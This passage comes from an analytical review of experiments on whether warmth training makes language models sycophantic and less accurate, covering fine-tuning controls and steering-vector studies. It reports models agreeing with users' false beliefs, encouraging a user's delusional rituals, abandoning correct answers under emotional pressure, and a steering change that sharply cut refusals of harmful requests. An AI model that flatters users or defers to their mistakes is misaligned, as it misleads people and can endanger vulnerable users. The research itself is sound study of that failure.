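- T, the effect of the tone that the researchers asked for

If the effects simply add up, the extra errors compared with the original model are:

- warm model: F + R + T(warm)
- cold model: F + R + T(cold)
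- no-tone model, trained on the replies as they were: F

Subtracting the cold model's extra errors from the warm model's leaves the effect of the warm tone minus that of the cold tone, T(warm) − T(cold), so a large difference could mean that warmth does harm, that coldness helps, or both. Subtracting the no-tone model's extra errors leaves R + T(warm), where R is the effect of rewriting itself. If rewriting improves the replies, R is negative and can offset harm done by warmth. Isolating T(warm) requires a control trained on replies that the same rewriting model has put into a neutral tone.

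Training also has to change the cold model as much as the warm one. Researchers usually train both with the same learning rate, which sets how far a model's parameters move in response to each batch of examples. But a model also changes more when the examples are unlike what it would have written. Chatbots already answer factual questions in a fairly dry style, so cold replies may change them less than replies in the voice of a close friend. A cold model could then keep its accuracy because training altered it less.

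### The Oxford cold control

Ibrahim and colleagues made their cold training set by having GPT-4o remove the warmth from replies it had already made warm. The instructions asked for concise, direct messages that kept the facts but left out encouragement and the word "we". If GPT-4o had distorted a fact while making a reply warmer, the cold version would probably contain the same mistake, so such mistakes are unlikely to explain why warm and cold models differ.

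After training on cold replies, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o had error rates between 3 percentage points higher and 13 percentage points lower than the original models, depending on the model and condition. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

The 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, gives separate figures for questions with and without a false belief for two of these models. Averaged over the nine contexts, the error rates are as follows (the last column is calculated before rounding):

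| Model | Version | Errors, no false belief | Errors, false belief stated | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | Original | 21.3% | 28.7% | 7.4 |
| Llama-70B | Cold | 15.7% | 22.3% | 6.5 |
| Llama-70B | Warm | 27.0% | 35.8% | 8.7 |
| Qwen-32B | Original | 18.4% | 22.2% | 3.8 |
| Qwen-32B | Cold | 18.9% | 22.5% | 3.6 |
| Qwen-32B | Warm | 29.2% | 39.4% | 10.2 |

Cold training made neither model more likely to adopt a user's mistake. Relative to the original models, the cold models' sycophancy-specific gap, G, is −0.8 points for Llama-70B and −0.2 for Qwen-32B. Relative to the cold models, the warm models' G is 2.2 points for Llama-70B and 6.6 for Qwen-32B. This is the best evidence from any control that something in the warm replies, and not just the extra training, increased agreement.

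The cold control is less informative about the general loss of accuracy. Qwen-32B is the simpler case, because cold training barely changed its error rate and warm training raised it by about 11 points. Llama-70B's error rate fell by about 6 points with cold training and rose by about 6 with warm training. If coldness itself caused the improvement, warmth raised error by about 6 points. If training on these conversations would have helped Llama-70B in any tone, warmth also cancelled that gain, and its full effect was about 11 points. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't train any model on the original replies or on a neutral rewrite, so their results fit either explanation.

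The cold Llama-70B may also have a slight advantage because it declined 710 medical prompts, compared with 50 for the warm version, and the scores exclude refusals. This could account for at most about 5 points on the medical test and little more than 1 point on the four-test average.

The GPT-4o control is weaker because the cold model was trained at a lower learning rate than the warm one, which alone could explain why it stayed close to the original. OpenAI lets customers adjust the learning rate only through a multiplier. Ibrahim and colleagues used 0.25 for the warm model and 0.1 for the cold one, because cold training was more prone to "abrupt drops and instability". They chose the multipliers to match how warmth changed in the open models during training.

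The GPT-4o result also seems less clear-cut. The preprint covered only Qwen-32B and Llama-70B, and reported significant differences between warm and cold models in around 90% of conditions. If those results still hold and each model contributes equally to the published 79%, only a little over half of GPT-4o's differences were significant. GPT-4o already made few errors, so differences were harder to detect.

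Llama-8B and Mistral-Small had no cold control. It would have been most useful for these two models because their results after warmth training look most like general damage.

### The no-tone control

Shi and colleagues ran the comparison that the Oxford team left out. They rebuilt the ShareGPT training set with the same method, but with 15,870 conversations instead of 1,617. A no-tone version kept ChatGPT's original replies, a warm version used the Oxford warmth instructions, and an adaptive version varied the tone by topic. They trained three 8-billion-parameter models: Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and a DeepSeek-R1 model built on Qwen3.

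Three of their tests use questions from the same sources as the Oxford tests and have known answers: TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA. The average changes in accuracy on these, in percentage points, are as follows:

| Model | No-tone training | Warm training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.3 | −6.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | −5.7 | −6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | −9.0 | −5.3 |

The no-tone models lost about as much accuracy as the warm ones. The warm models' losses are close to the Oxford average of 7.4 points, so without the no-tone control they would have looked like a replication. Results across all the tests are less uniform. In 30 comparisons between a no-tone model and its warm counterpart, excluding a test of empathy in counselling, the no-tone model scored lower in 16, higher in 11 and the same in 3. DeepSeek-R1 accounts for half of the 16 lower scores. For Llama, the only model the Oxford team also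 used, the warm version did worse on six of ten tests and better on three. Many of these differences are only a few points, which could easily be chance on a test of 500 questions.

The no-tone models also became less empathetic. On the counselling test, which scores empathy from 1 to 5, no-tone training lowered Qwen3's score from 3.95 to 3.04, Llama's from 3.47 to 3.25 and DeepSeek-R1's from 3.55 to 3.19. Warm training raised Llama's to 4.28 and DeepSeek-R1's to 4.49. No-tone training was in effect mildly cold training, and these models still lost accuracy. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning on ShareGPT can reduce accuracy without making a model warmer.

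It is much weaker evidence about sycophancy. Shi and colleagues tested sycophancy with 900 multiple-choice questions on philosophy, politics and research on language technology. Each question came with a profile of a user who had expressed an opinion, and an answer counted as sycophantic if it matched that opinion. The original models matched it so often that they had almost no room to get worse. Converting the published rates to numbers of questions gives the following:

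| Model | Non-sycophantic answers out of 900, original | No-tone | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 38 | 32 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58 | 37 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 39 | 19 | 27 |

The warm and no-tone models differ by 3 to 8 questions out of 900. An effect as large as the Oxford team's average G of 3.4 points would be about 30 questions here and would reduce Llama's score almost to zero, so the test could hardly have detected it. The questions are also about opinions, so a model that matches the user's view is not necessarily wrong. Because the model only picks a letter, its tone has little chance to affect the answer.

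The unrewritten replies may also be worse training examples than the rewritten ones. The ShareGPT collection dates from 2023 or earlier, so an early version of ChatGPT wrote the no-tone replies, whereas a newer model probably produced the warm versions. This difference seems to matter in the mathematics test, where no-tone training lowered Llama's score by 14 points and warm training raised it by 2. Friendliness is unlikely to improve arithmetic, so the rewriting probably made the solutions clearer or better organised. In the notation above, R would then be negative, and equal losses for the no-tone and warm models could mean that the benefit of rewriting cancelled the harm of warmth.

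This objection is only partly convincing. The adaptive replies were rewritten too, and the models trained on them lost about as much accuracy on the three factual tests as the warm models did. Training a model on neutral rewrites of every reply would settle the question.

### Emojis and compliments

An independent researcher has run a smaller experiment that avoids the problem of old replies. They took 2,500 opening questions from ShareGPT and had GPT-4o answer them again. They also added 250 harmful requests with refusals, because fine-tuning of any sort can weaken a model's tendency to refuse. They then trained copies of a model, apparently GPT-4o itself, on different versions of this set:

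| Version | What changed in the replies |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing |
| Warm | GPT-4o rewrote them in a warm, friendly tone |
| Cold | GPT-4o rewrote them in a cold, serious tone |
| Emoji | Emojis added, with the words unchanged |
| Compliment | A compliment to the user added at the start where suitable, with the rest unchanged |
| Emoji despite instructions | The emoji replies, with system prompts during training that asked for a professional or serious manner |

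The neutral model is a better control than either team's. If the trained model was GPT-4o, it learned from its own answers, so there was little distribution shift, and the same model wrote both the original and rewritten replies.

The tests measured how far a model goes along with a user's delusions. In each conversation, xAI's Grok 3 followed a script to play a user who becomes steadily more erratic over ten messages. A judge model then scored how firmly the chatbot pushed back, how much it confirmed the delusions and how often it recommended therapy. The researcher used only nine scripts and ran each one 15 times.

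The warm model did worse than the neutral one, and the cold model did better. The compliment model and the model trained to use emojis despite instructions seemed slightly worse than the neutral model. The ordinary emoji model also scored a little worse, but the difference was well within the margin of error. A second judge model and a second test of the same kind gave broadly similar results, although the researcher used the second judge on only one run of each script.

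The neutral model falls between the warm and cold ones, which suggests that both tones have an effect. If this also holds for factual questions, a comparison between warm and cold models, like the Oxford one, will overstate the harm warmth does compared with an ordinary tone. The improvement in Llama-70B after cold training also suggests that a cold tone has an effect.

The judge models may have mistaken a friendly manner for agreement, so the researcher also read some transcripts. The researcher thought the scores were reasonable but found the models more alike than different. When a user believed signs were leading them to a particular person, the warm model told them to trust their intuition, while the neutral model advised them to stay open to other outcomes. In another conversation, both models encouraged a user who was hearing whispers to continue with moon rituals. The cold model was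 less sycophantic partly because it was sceptical in general.

The emoji and compliment models test whether any friendly signal is enough to cause sycophancy. The emoji result is inconclusive, since nine scripts are too few to detect a small effect. Emojis are also a poor substitute for warmth as the Oxford team defines it, because they can make a reply look cheerful without suggesting concern for the user. The compliment model is more informative because its training replies differed from the neutral ones only in the opening compliment. If the slight decline is real, the model learned something from the compliments that also affected the rest of its replies.

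### A character or an opening line

The researcher suggests two explanations for these results. Training may bring out a sycophantic character, as in the persona account described earlier. Or, as in the simpler mechanism described with that account, the model may keep its old character while its own opening words shape the rest of its response.

System prompts provide some evidence for the second explanation. Telling a model to add compliments or emojis made the results more extreme than training it on replies that contained them. In the compliment training set, praise comes before a reply that GPT-4o wrote without it, so the model learns to give a compliment and then continue as if it hadn't. A model that is only instructed to give compliments hasn't been trained to do this, so its compliment can influence the rest of its reply. The warm rewriting changed entire replies, so it didn't train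 the models to separate a friendly opening from what follows.

The model trained to use emojis despite instructions is relevant to the first explanation. If a system prompt asks for a serious manner and the example reply is still full of emojis, the instruction can't account for them, so the model should learn to use emojis as a habit of its own. The persona account predicts that this changes the model's character more than ordinary emoji training. The differences are in the predicted direction but too small to rely on.

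Researchers could test the effect of the opening words directly by having the warm model continue from a neutral first sentence and the original model continue from a warm one. If the warm model still agrees with false beliefs after a neutral opening, its training changed more than its opening words. If the original model starts agreeing after a warm opening, the opening alone is enough to cause the agreement. Both effects may exist, in which case the test would measure the size of each.

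### Trouble reproducing the false-belief result

The same researcher had difficulty reproducing the Oxford result on false beliefs. When a user asserted a wrong answer, the model changed from right to wrong on some questions, as expected, but from wrong to right on a similar number.

A chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so some would change from right to wrong, and others from wrong to right, without any influence from the user. If a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, two attempts will differ 32% of the time, with half of the changes in each direction. Sycophancy is the surplus of changes from right to wrong over changes from wrong to right. In the Oxford data this surplus is between about 4 and 7 points for the original Qwen-32B and Llama-70B, so a small replication could miss it. The method Ibrahim and colleagues use "directly measures user-influenced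 answer changes", as they write, only on average over many questions.

The researcher also found that some TruthfulQA questions were unsuitable. One asks what happens if you open an umbrella indoors, and the listed wrong answer is that it brings bad luck. The judge model may mark an answer wrong for saying that people consider it bad luck, which is true. Warm models may be more likely to mention folk beliefs sympathetically, so some of their extra errors on this test may come from the marking. The researcher didn't have access to the Oxford code or data, so the failed reproduction may also be due to differences in method.

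### Why the controls seem to disagree

Cold and neutral training did little or no harm in the Oxford experiment, but no-tone training did a lot of harm in the experiment by Shi and colleagues. One likely reason is the amount of training. Shi and colleagues trained on about 15,900 conversations once, in batches of 32, for roughly 500 updates to the model. The Oxford team trained on 1,617 conversations twice, in batches of 16. If each conversation counts as one example, that makes roughly 200 updates, at half the learning rate. Measured as updates times learning rate, Shi and colleagues' models had about five times as much training, which could explain much of the harm.

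They also used smaller models, which may be easier to damage. The Oxford cold control included only models with at least 32 billion parameters. Both experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, but the Oxford team didn't train a cold version of it. If a cold version lost several points of accuracy, model size could explain the difference between the two results. If it lost none, the amount of training or the quality of the old replies would be a more likely cause.

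The tests also differ. The Oxford models wrote free-form answers, whereas Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for TruthfulQA and MedQA, and exact matching for TriviaQA. If a warm model's opening words steer the rest of its answer, a test that requires only a letter will miss most of the effect.

The instructions Shi and colleagues used during testing may also have hidden some warmth. On ten of the eleven tests, the scores they report for the original Llama match those of the same model with a system prompt that forbids emotional language. If they used this prompt with the trained versions, it would have discouraged the warm model from writing in the style it had learned.

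The ShareGPT conversations could also teach some agreement, whatever their tone. Both teams drew a sixth of their conversations from a category for refusals, which the Oxford team defined by searching the chatbot's replies for phrases such as "I apologize" and "I'm sorry". Chatbots also use these phrases when they back down after an objection, so the category may contain many examples of this. One warm reply printed in the preprint looks like a result of training on such examples. Asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, the warm Mistral-Small apologised for an earlier mix-up that had never happened, told the user they were right and gave the wrong name. The cold rewriting probably removed many such apologies from the training data, which might be one reason the cold models did well. Nobody has reported how common these apologies are, but they would be easy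 to count.

The results fit together if fine-tuning has two separate effects. First, heavy training of a small model on old chatbot replies reduces its accuracy whatever their tone, which explains some of the harm attributed to warmth. Second, the tone, or the validation that came with it, changes how readily a model goes along with a user. The Oxford cold control and the tests with delusional users support this second effect, and Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test was not sensitive enough to count against it. It remains unknown how much of the second effect is due to tone alone, because the warm rewriting in every experiment may also have added validation.

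### The experiment still missing

To separate tone from content, researchers would have to vary them independently. They could collect 4,000 prompts, 1,000 of which contain a mistaken belief. A single model would write a plain list of points for replying to each prompt. For each prompt with a mistaken belief, it would write two lists, one that corrects the user and one that agrees. The same model would then turn each list into a warm reply and a cold reply of about equal length. Like those proposed earlier, the warmth instructions would ask for friendliness without validation.

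This produces four training sets, but they are not enough. A model that sees 1,000 corrections will probably learn to correct people in either tone, and a model that sees 1,000 endorsements will probably learn to agree, so the effect of tone could disappear. The researchers should therefore also train a warm model and a cold model on the 3,000 ordinary prompts alone, where the question of disagreement never arises. Each explanation predicts different results:

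| Training replies | If tone itself causes agreement | If only content matters |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes to respond to | Warm model more sycophantic than cold | No difference |
| Corrections | Warm model still somewhat more sycophantic, unless the corrections outweigh the tone | Both rarely sycophantic |
| Agreement | Both sycophantic, warm model possibly more so | Both equally sycophantic |

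The same models could also show whether changing sycophancy changes warmth. A model trained on cold replies that agree with users might sound warmer on ordinary questions, and one trained on cold corrections might sound colder. None of the existing controls measured this, although the link as defined here includes a fall in warmth when sycophancy falls.

The models being compared should be trained with the same settings and changed by the same amount. The researchers could save copies of each model during training, measure how much each copy's predictions on unrelated text differ from the original model's, and compare copies with equal differences. They should also add the same ordinary replies to every training set. Training on one narrow type of example leaves clear traces of those examples in a model's activations, so a model trained only on one style may be a poor guide to the broader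 training that commercial chatbots receive.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a G of 3 points, researchers would need roughly 6,500 independent answers from each model in each condition, assuming all four error rates in the formula for G are about 25%. They would need fewer if they compared answers to the same questions. A smaller test could still detect a gap like Qwen-32B's but would probably miss one like Llama-70B's.

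## Whether warmth and agreement can be separated inside a model

Control models show how training in one tone changes a model's answers, but not whether tone and agreement depend on the same internal processes. Researchers can test this more directly by changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. If warmth and sycophancy depend on the same pattern of activations, a change that reduces one should also reduce the other.

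### How steering vectors work

To make a steering vector for warmth, researchers run a model on a set of warm replies and a matching set of cold ones. At one layer they record the activations for each reply, which are a list of up to several thousand numbers, and average them within each set. The steering vector is the difference between the averages:

v = mean activation for warm replies − mean activation for cold replies

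They then add a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model is answering:

new activation = old activation + α × v

A positive α should make the answers warmer and a negative α colder. The model's parameters stay the same, so researchers can switch the effect on and off.

Suppose, in an invented example, that an activation has only two numbers. Warm replies average (5, 3) and cold ones (1, 1), so the warmth vector is (4, 2). Sycophantic replies average (4, 6) and candid ones (2, 2), so the sycophancy vector is (2, 4). The usual measure of overlap is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. For these two vectors it is (4 × 2 + 2 × 4) / (√20 × √20) = 0.8. Subtracting the sycophancy vector therefore moves the activation 80% as far in the cold direction as subtracting the warmth vector would.

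An overlap like this means that the two sets of examples shift the activations in similar ways, but it doesn't explain why. If the warm examples also agree with the user more, or are longer, the warmth vector will include agreement or length. The overlap also doesn't show how the model will behave, because the later layers determine how a change in activations affects the answer.

A vector can also reflect chance differences between the examples used to compute it. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a direction that distinguishes cases where a model gives up a correct answer under pressure from cases where it keeps the answer. They scored directions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen example of giving in ranks above a randomly chosen example of holding firm, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In a pilot with 52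 examples from Qwen2.5-1.5B, the direction scored 0.81 on the examples used to compute it but 0.53 on held-out questions. Each activation has over 1,500 numbers, so with this few examples, some direction will separate almost any two groups. With more data, the best held-out score was still only 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama-3.2-1B.

This is less of a worry when a vector changes a model's behaviour on new questions, as most of those below do, but it is a good reason to distrust a vector when the only evidence for it is that it separates the examples it was built from.

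### Warmth and sycophancy in Llama 2

In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested warmth and sycophancy vectors together in Llama 2 7B Chat, an assistant that Meta released in 2023. They took the sycophancy vector from two-choice questions about language technology research, in which one answer matches an opinion the user has stated.

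To build the warmth steering vector, the researchers had newer language models write 1,000 prompts, each with five replies ranging from very cold to very warm. All five replies had to keep the same facts, advice and degree of disagreement. The vector is the difference between the very warm and very cold replies. This isolates manner much better than the Oxford rewriting did, but the researchers still counted validation as a possible sign of warmth, and the very warm reply was longer than the very cold one for about 80% of prompts.

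They then measured how often the model gave a higher probability to the sycophantic answer than to the alternative, and to the very warm reply than to the very cold one:

| Steering | Preferred the sycophantic answer | Preferred the warm reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Against sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| Towards warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Both | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, with the vectors made independent | 51.5% | 42.0–43.0% |

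Steering against sycophancy cut warmth by 35 points, almost as much as it cut sycophancy. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain this, because a broken model choosing between two randomly ordered answers would pick each about half the time. The steered model chose the very cold reply nearly three times out of four, even though those replies were written to show rejection, contempt or callous distance.

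One possible reason is that the vector captures something broader than agreement. In both tests, the model chooses between an answer the user would probably like and one they would not. A vector that makes the model favour whatever pleases the user would raise both scores, and subtracting it would lower both. The preference view predicts this shared tendency, since people's approval rewards pleasing answers of both kinds. But a model could also have learned it from text in which people try to please each other.

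Steering towards warmth, by contrast, left sycophancy unchanged. This is weak evidence against the Oxford result, because the test could hardly have detected an increase. The model already preferred the sycophantic answer 85% of the time, and the warmth vector raised warmth by only 4.5 points. The published percentages are all multiples of half a point, which suggests 200 questions per test, so that gain would amount to nine questions.

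The two combined conditions are more informative, because sycophancy there is far from its ceiling. When the researchers steered against sycophancy and towards warmth together, the model preferred the sycophantic answer 51.5% of the time, compared with 46.0% when they steered against sycophancy alone. The direction of this difference is consistent with the Oxford result, but a difference of 11 questions could easily be chance.

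Ogasawara and colleagues could have learned more from the same runs by reporting how strongly the model preferred each answer, as they do for other pairs of traits. A count of preferences misses cases where a model becomes more confident in a sycophantic answer it already prefers. The researchers repeated some of their experiments on Qwen 3 8B, but not the one on warmth and sycophancy, so all of these figures come from a single model.

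### The overlap that remained

The last row of the table comes from a method meant to stop the two vectors from interfering with each other. It describes each activation as a multiple of the warmth vector, plus a multiple of the sycophancy vector, plus a remainder. In the invented example, the activation (6, 6) is 1 × (4, 2) + 1 × (2, 4). Reducing the sycophancy multiple from 1 to 0 gives (4, 2) and leaves the warmth multiple at 1.

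With this method, the model preferred the warm reply 42–43% of the time instead of 30%, and sycophancy stayed at 51.5%. The researchers conclude that they mostly decoupled the two traits. But warmth was still almost 20 points below its starting level, and they think some warmth is "intrinsically tied to sycophancy".

We can't be sure how much of the improvement comes from separating the traits. Going from (6, 6) to (4, 2) means subtracting the sycophancy vector, which ordinary steering also does. A method that adds fixed amounts should therefore have the same effect however we describe the activation. Only a method that sets each amount to a target value can have a different effect, because the change it makes depends on where the activation started. The researchers tried both kinds, and warmth reached 42.0% with fixed amounts and 43.0% with target values. By their equations, the fixed-amount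 result should have equalled the 30.0% from ordinary steering, unless the strength of the steering also changed.

The activations also remained entangled. After the change of description, the region for replies that are warm but not sycophantic still contained very few examples. Ogasawara and colleagues suspect that some examples show both traits despite their efforts, but their own check of the warmth data gives little support for this. On 503 of the 1,000 prompts, the reply was supposed to contradict the user, and the judge model, GPT-6 Astra, found no reply at any level of warmth that endorsed the user's belief. The data therefore included hundreds of warm corrections, but few of the model's activations for them fell in the region that the two vectors define for such replies.

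Llama 2 may process a warm correction much as it processes agreement, which would be good evidence for a deep link. Or the sycophancy vector, which comes from opinions about language technology, may be a poor measure of agreement in replies on other subjects. The paper's appendix makes the second explanation more plausible. There, activations for sycophantic answers remained close to those for cold replies, the opposite of what the link predicts. If sycophancy resembled coldness, steering against it should have made the model warmer. The two sets of activations come from different questions in different formats, so their positions probably reflect more than the traits.

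The paper also illustrates what successful separation would look like, using the example of a user who feels down and wants to eat ice cream to cheer up. When the researchers steered towards warmth and against sycophancy, the model was understanding but pointed out the drawbacks and suggested healthier alternatives. When they steered towards sycophancy without warmth, it went along with the plan without being especially comforting. This is one example, but it shows that steering can produce both combinations that a fixed link would rule out.

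### Praise, opinions and facts

Researchers have had more success separating kinds of sycophancy from each other. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared sycophantic agreement (repeating a user's false claim), genuine agreement (repeating a true one) and exaggerated praise for the user. They used arithmetic problems and simple facts, and independently varied whether the claim was true and whether praise was present.

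In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the vectors for genuine and sycophantic agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The praise vector's similarity to both stayed below 0.2 throughout. Steering towards sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by 17 points on average across layers, and genuine agreement and praise by about one point at most. Steering praise in Llama 3.1 8B changed praise by 39 points and one of the other behaviours by 8.

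Praise is the closest of these behaviours to warmth, so its independence from agreement is some evidence against the link. The result on simple problems is weak, because Vennemeyer and colleagues used only questions that the model could answer correctly without prompting, and it almost never agreed with false claims before steering. Steering might have pushed the model towards agreement, but not enough to change such confident answers. The researchers also steered the model on harder questions from TruthfulQA, where it agreed with misinformation 49.8% of the time before steering, and the praise vector still had no measurable effect on agreement. Sycophancy had plenty of room to rise there, so this is one of the better results for the view that a friendly manner and agreement are separable.

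But praise isn't the same as warmth. "You are fantastic" is flattery, and the surveys described earlier found that flattery often fails to make a chatbot seem warm. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not study emotional validation, which the Oxford instructions asked for, and list it among the behaviours that still need testing.

They also explain why a single sycophancy vector can work even if sycophancy is several things. The vector is the difference between two averages, so it overlaps with every feature that distinguishes the two groups, and one made from a mixed set of examples will change several behaviours at once. Likewise, if the sycophantic answers behind the Llama 2 result were also the more pleasant ones, subtracting the vector would remove some pleasantness even if the model represents pleasantness and agreement separately.

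Sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions may also be separate, depending on the model. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared steering vectors for the two in conversations where a user pushes back against the assistant. In Gemma-3-12B, the vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each also worked well for steering the other kind of sycophancy. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity was −0.11, and the opinion vector could change sycophancy about opinions by 59 points, while the fact vector could change it by only 19.

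This limits what we can infer from the Llama 2 experiment about the Oxford result, which concerns factual errors. If Llama 2 resembles its successor, a vector taken from opinion questions may reveal little about factual sycophancy. Gemma and Llama, which come from different developers, also organise the same two behaviours differently. That counts against a universal arrangement inside models, but it doesn't show which stage of training caused the difference.

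### Kind characters and lively moods

Steering can also test the persona account, in which warmth training makes the model play a more accommodating character. Chen and colleagues (2025) developed a method that automatically turns a written description of a trait, such as sycophancy, into contrasting replies and computes a "persona vector" from them. Researchers can use these vectors to monitor a trait as well as change it. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) asked whether vectors for ordinary roles, made without any data about sycophancy, could be used in the same way.

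Each role vector is the difference between a model's activations when it plays a role and when it answers as its usual self. Kelkar and colleagues steered Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B with these vectors on questions about philosophy in which the user states an opinion. They measured the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the sycophantic answer and the alternative. Without steering, this was 1.01 for Gemma and 3.00 for Qwen. Steering changed it as follows:

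| Vector | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Made specifically against sycophancy | −0.88 | −1.97 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −1.82 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −2.27 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −1.70 |
| Peacekeeper | −0.05 | – |
| Pacifist | +0.10 | – |
| Collaborator | +0.05 | – |
| Random vectors, average | −0.15 | −0.76 |

The three critical roles had, on average, 68% of the effect of the purpose-built vector in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. The Qwen figure is less impressive because random vectors of the same size also reduced Qwen's sycophancy considerably. Dashes mark roles where the researchers steered Qwen away from the role or where steering made its answers degenerate into repetition.

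Steering Gemma towards Peacekeeper or Collaborator, two of the more accommodating roles, had close to zero effect on its sycophancy. If a kind character brought agreement with it, these roles should have made Gemma clearly more sycophantic, and there was room for an increase because it chose the sycophantic answer only about 60% of the time. This fits the role-play study by Shah and colleagues in one respect, since even their agreeable characters mostly agreed with users less than the default assistant did.

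Cosine similarity was also a poor guide to how these vectors affected behaviour. Every role vector was nearly at right angles to the purpose-built sycophancy vector (absolute similarity below 0.17), yet several had effects similar to it. In Gemma, the Judge vector was closer to Peacekeeper (similarity 0.65) than to either of the other critical roles, but it reduced sycophancy about ten times as much as Peacekeeper did. Kelkar and colleagues rightly say that their vectors are geometrically separate but may still act through the same later mechanisms.

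They did not measure whether the critical roles made the models colder. One published reply from Gemma steered towards Skeptic is at least polite, with the phrase "must respectfully disagree". Repeating the Llama 2 warmth test with the Skeptic and Judge vectors would be useful and take little work. If sycophancy fell while warmth held up, the loss of warmth in Llama 2 would be specific to one vector. If warmth fell under every vector that reduced sycophancy, the case for a real link inside the model would be much stronger.

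Another approach is to look for the personality traits and emotions most similar to sycophancy. In *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025) made vectors for sycophancy and the six traits of the HEXACO personality model, using 200 pairs of contrasting examples for each. In four assistants with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, the sycophancy vector was most similar to the one for extraversion. It had little or no similarity to emotionality, the trait that covers empathy and attachment to others. It was also notably similar to honesty-humility, which is odd because the questionnaire describes people who flatter others to get what they want as low on that trait. Jain and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they report only similarities between vectors, without steering the models.

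Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, did steer three models, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen3, along two dimensions of emotion. Valence is how pleasant an emotion is, and arousal is how intense or activated it is, so joy and contentment are both pleasant but differ in arousal. They derived the two directions from 211,225 texts labelled with emotions. (Researchers at Anthropic found that emotions have a similar arrangement in Claude Sonnet 4.5.)

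Raising arousal made the models more sycophantic on three tests, and lowering it made them less so, while changing valence had less consistent effects. Raising arousal also made them more compliant in general, and their refusal rate on one set of harmful requests fell from 87% to 5%. Sun and colleagues attribute the change in refusals to word choice, because words such as "sorry" and "can't" are in a different emotional region from "sure". If sycophancy works the same way, steering may mainly change the opening words, which then shape the rest of the reply.

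Extraversion overlaps with arousal, since HEXACO describes extraverts as enthusiastic and energetic. Both studies therefore suggest that sycophancy may be closer to liveliness than to kindness. If so, a developer could make a model gentle and caring without making it much more agreeable, but making it excited might increase sycophancy. The evidence is thin, though, and pleasantness is a poor proxy for warmth. "I'm so sorry, that must have been awful" is a warm reply about something unpleasant, and a model steered towards pleasant emotions might be less likely to write it.

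### The same measurement on a base model

Nearly all of these experiments used finished assistants. Any stage of Llama 2 7B Chat's training could have led the model to represent warm and sycophantic replies similarly. An overlap in the finished model, however large or hard to remove, therefore does not show whether it came from human writing, people's preferences or Meta's choice of training data.

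Researchers could learn more by computing the same two vectors in the matching base model, using the same texts and the same layer. Llama 2 is a good candidate because Meta also released the base model, and its pretraining text dates from before ChatGPT. The possible results would have different implications:

| Overlap in the base model | Overlap in the assistant | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
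| Large | Large | The model learned the link from human text, and later training kept it |
| Small | Large | Examples, preferences or rewards created the link |
| Large | Small | Later training separated warmth from agreement |
| Small | Small | Any link in behaviour comes from elsewhere, such as the wording of a prompt |

A small overlap in the base model could also be due to noise in its vectors, which makes the link look weaker than it is. Base models don't consistently play an assistant, so their activations for warm and cold replies may vary more. Researchers can correct for this by splitting each set of examples in half and computing a vector from each half. Suppose the two warmth vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6, the two sycophancy vectors also have 0.6, and a warmth vector and a sycophancy vector have 0.3. The estimated overlap without noise is 0.3 / √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.5.

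Similarity alone would not be enough, for the reasons the role vectors illustrate. The researchers should also steer the base model towards warmth and count how often it goes on to correct a false statement. The test should be done in the base model because, if a warmth vector from the base model made the finished assistant agree more, the cause could be something the assistant's later layers learned during fine-tuning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found early sycophancy directions that could still steer the finished assistant, but this only shows that the directions survived.

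The researchers would also have to choose what kind of text the base model writes. Warmth and agreement might overlap in messages between friends but not in a doctor's letters, so testing only one format could be misleading. If the overlap appears in most formats, there is a strong case that it comes from human writing. If it appears only when the text looks like a conversation with a chatbot, the model may have learned it from chatbot transcripts in its pretraining data.

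Researchers could track the overlap between warmth and agreement through training in model families whose developers released a copy after each stage, such as OLMo 3. A jump after fine-tuning on examples would suggest that the content of those examples caused it, and a jump after preference training would suggest that people's choices or the reward model did.

Models also differ in how they react to emotion. Aamir and Bin Adil challenged correct answers either by asking "Are you sure?" or by saying that the answer was upsetting. Llama-3.2-1B switched to a wrong answer 52% of the time after the emotional appeal and 38% after the plain question. Qwen2.5-1.5B switched 38% of the time after the emotional appeal and 50% after the plain question. Aamir and Bin Adil suspect that the two developers' later training rewarded deference to different kinds of pressure, and suggest testing this by comparing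 base and instruction-tuned versions. If the base versions already differed in the same way, this explanation would be wrong.

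## What comparisons between chatbots show

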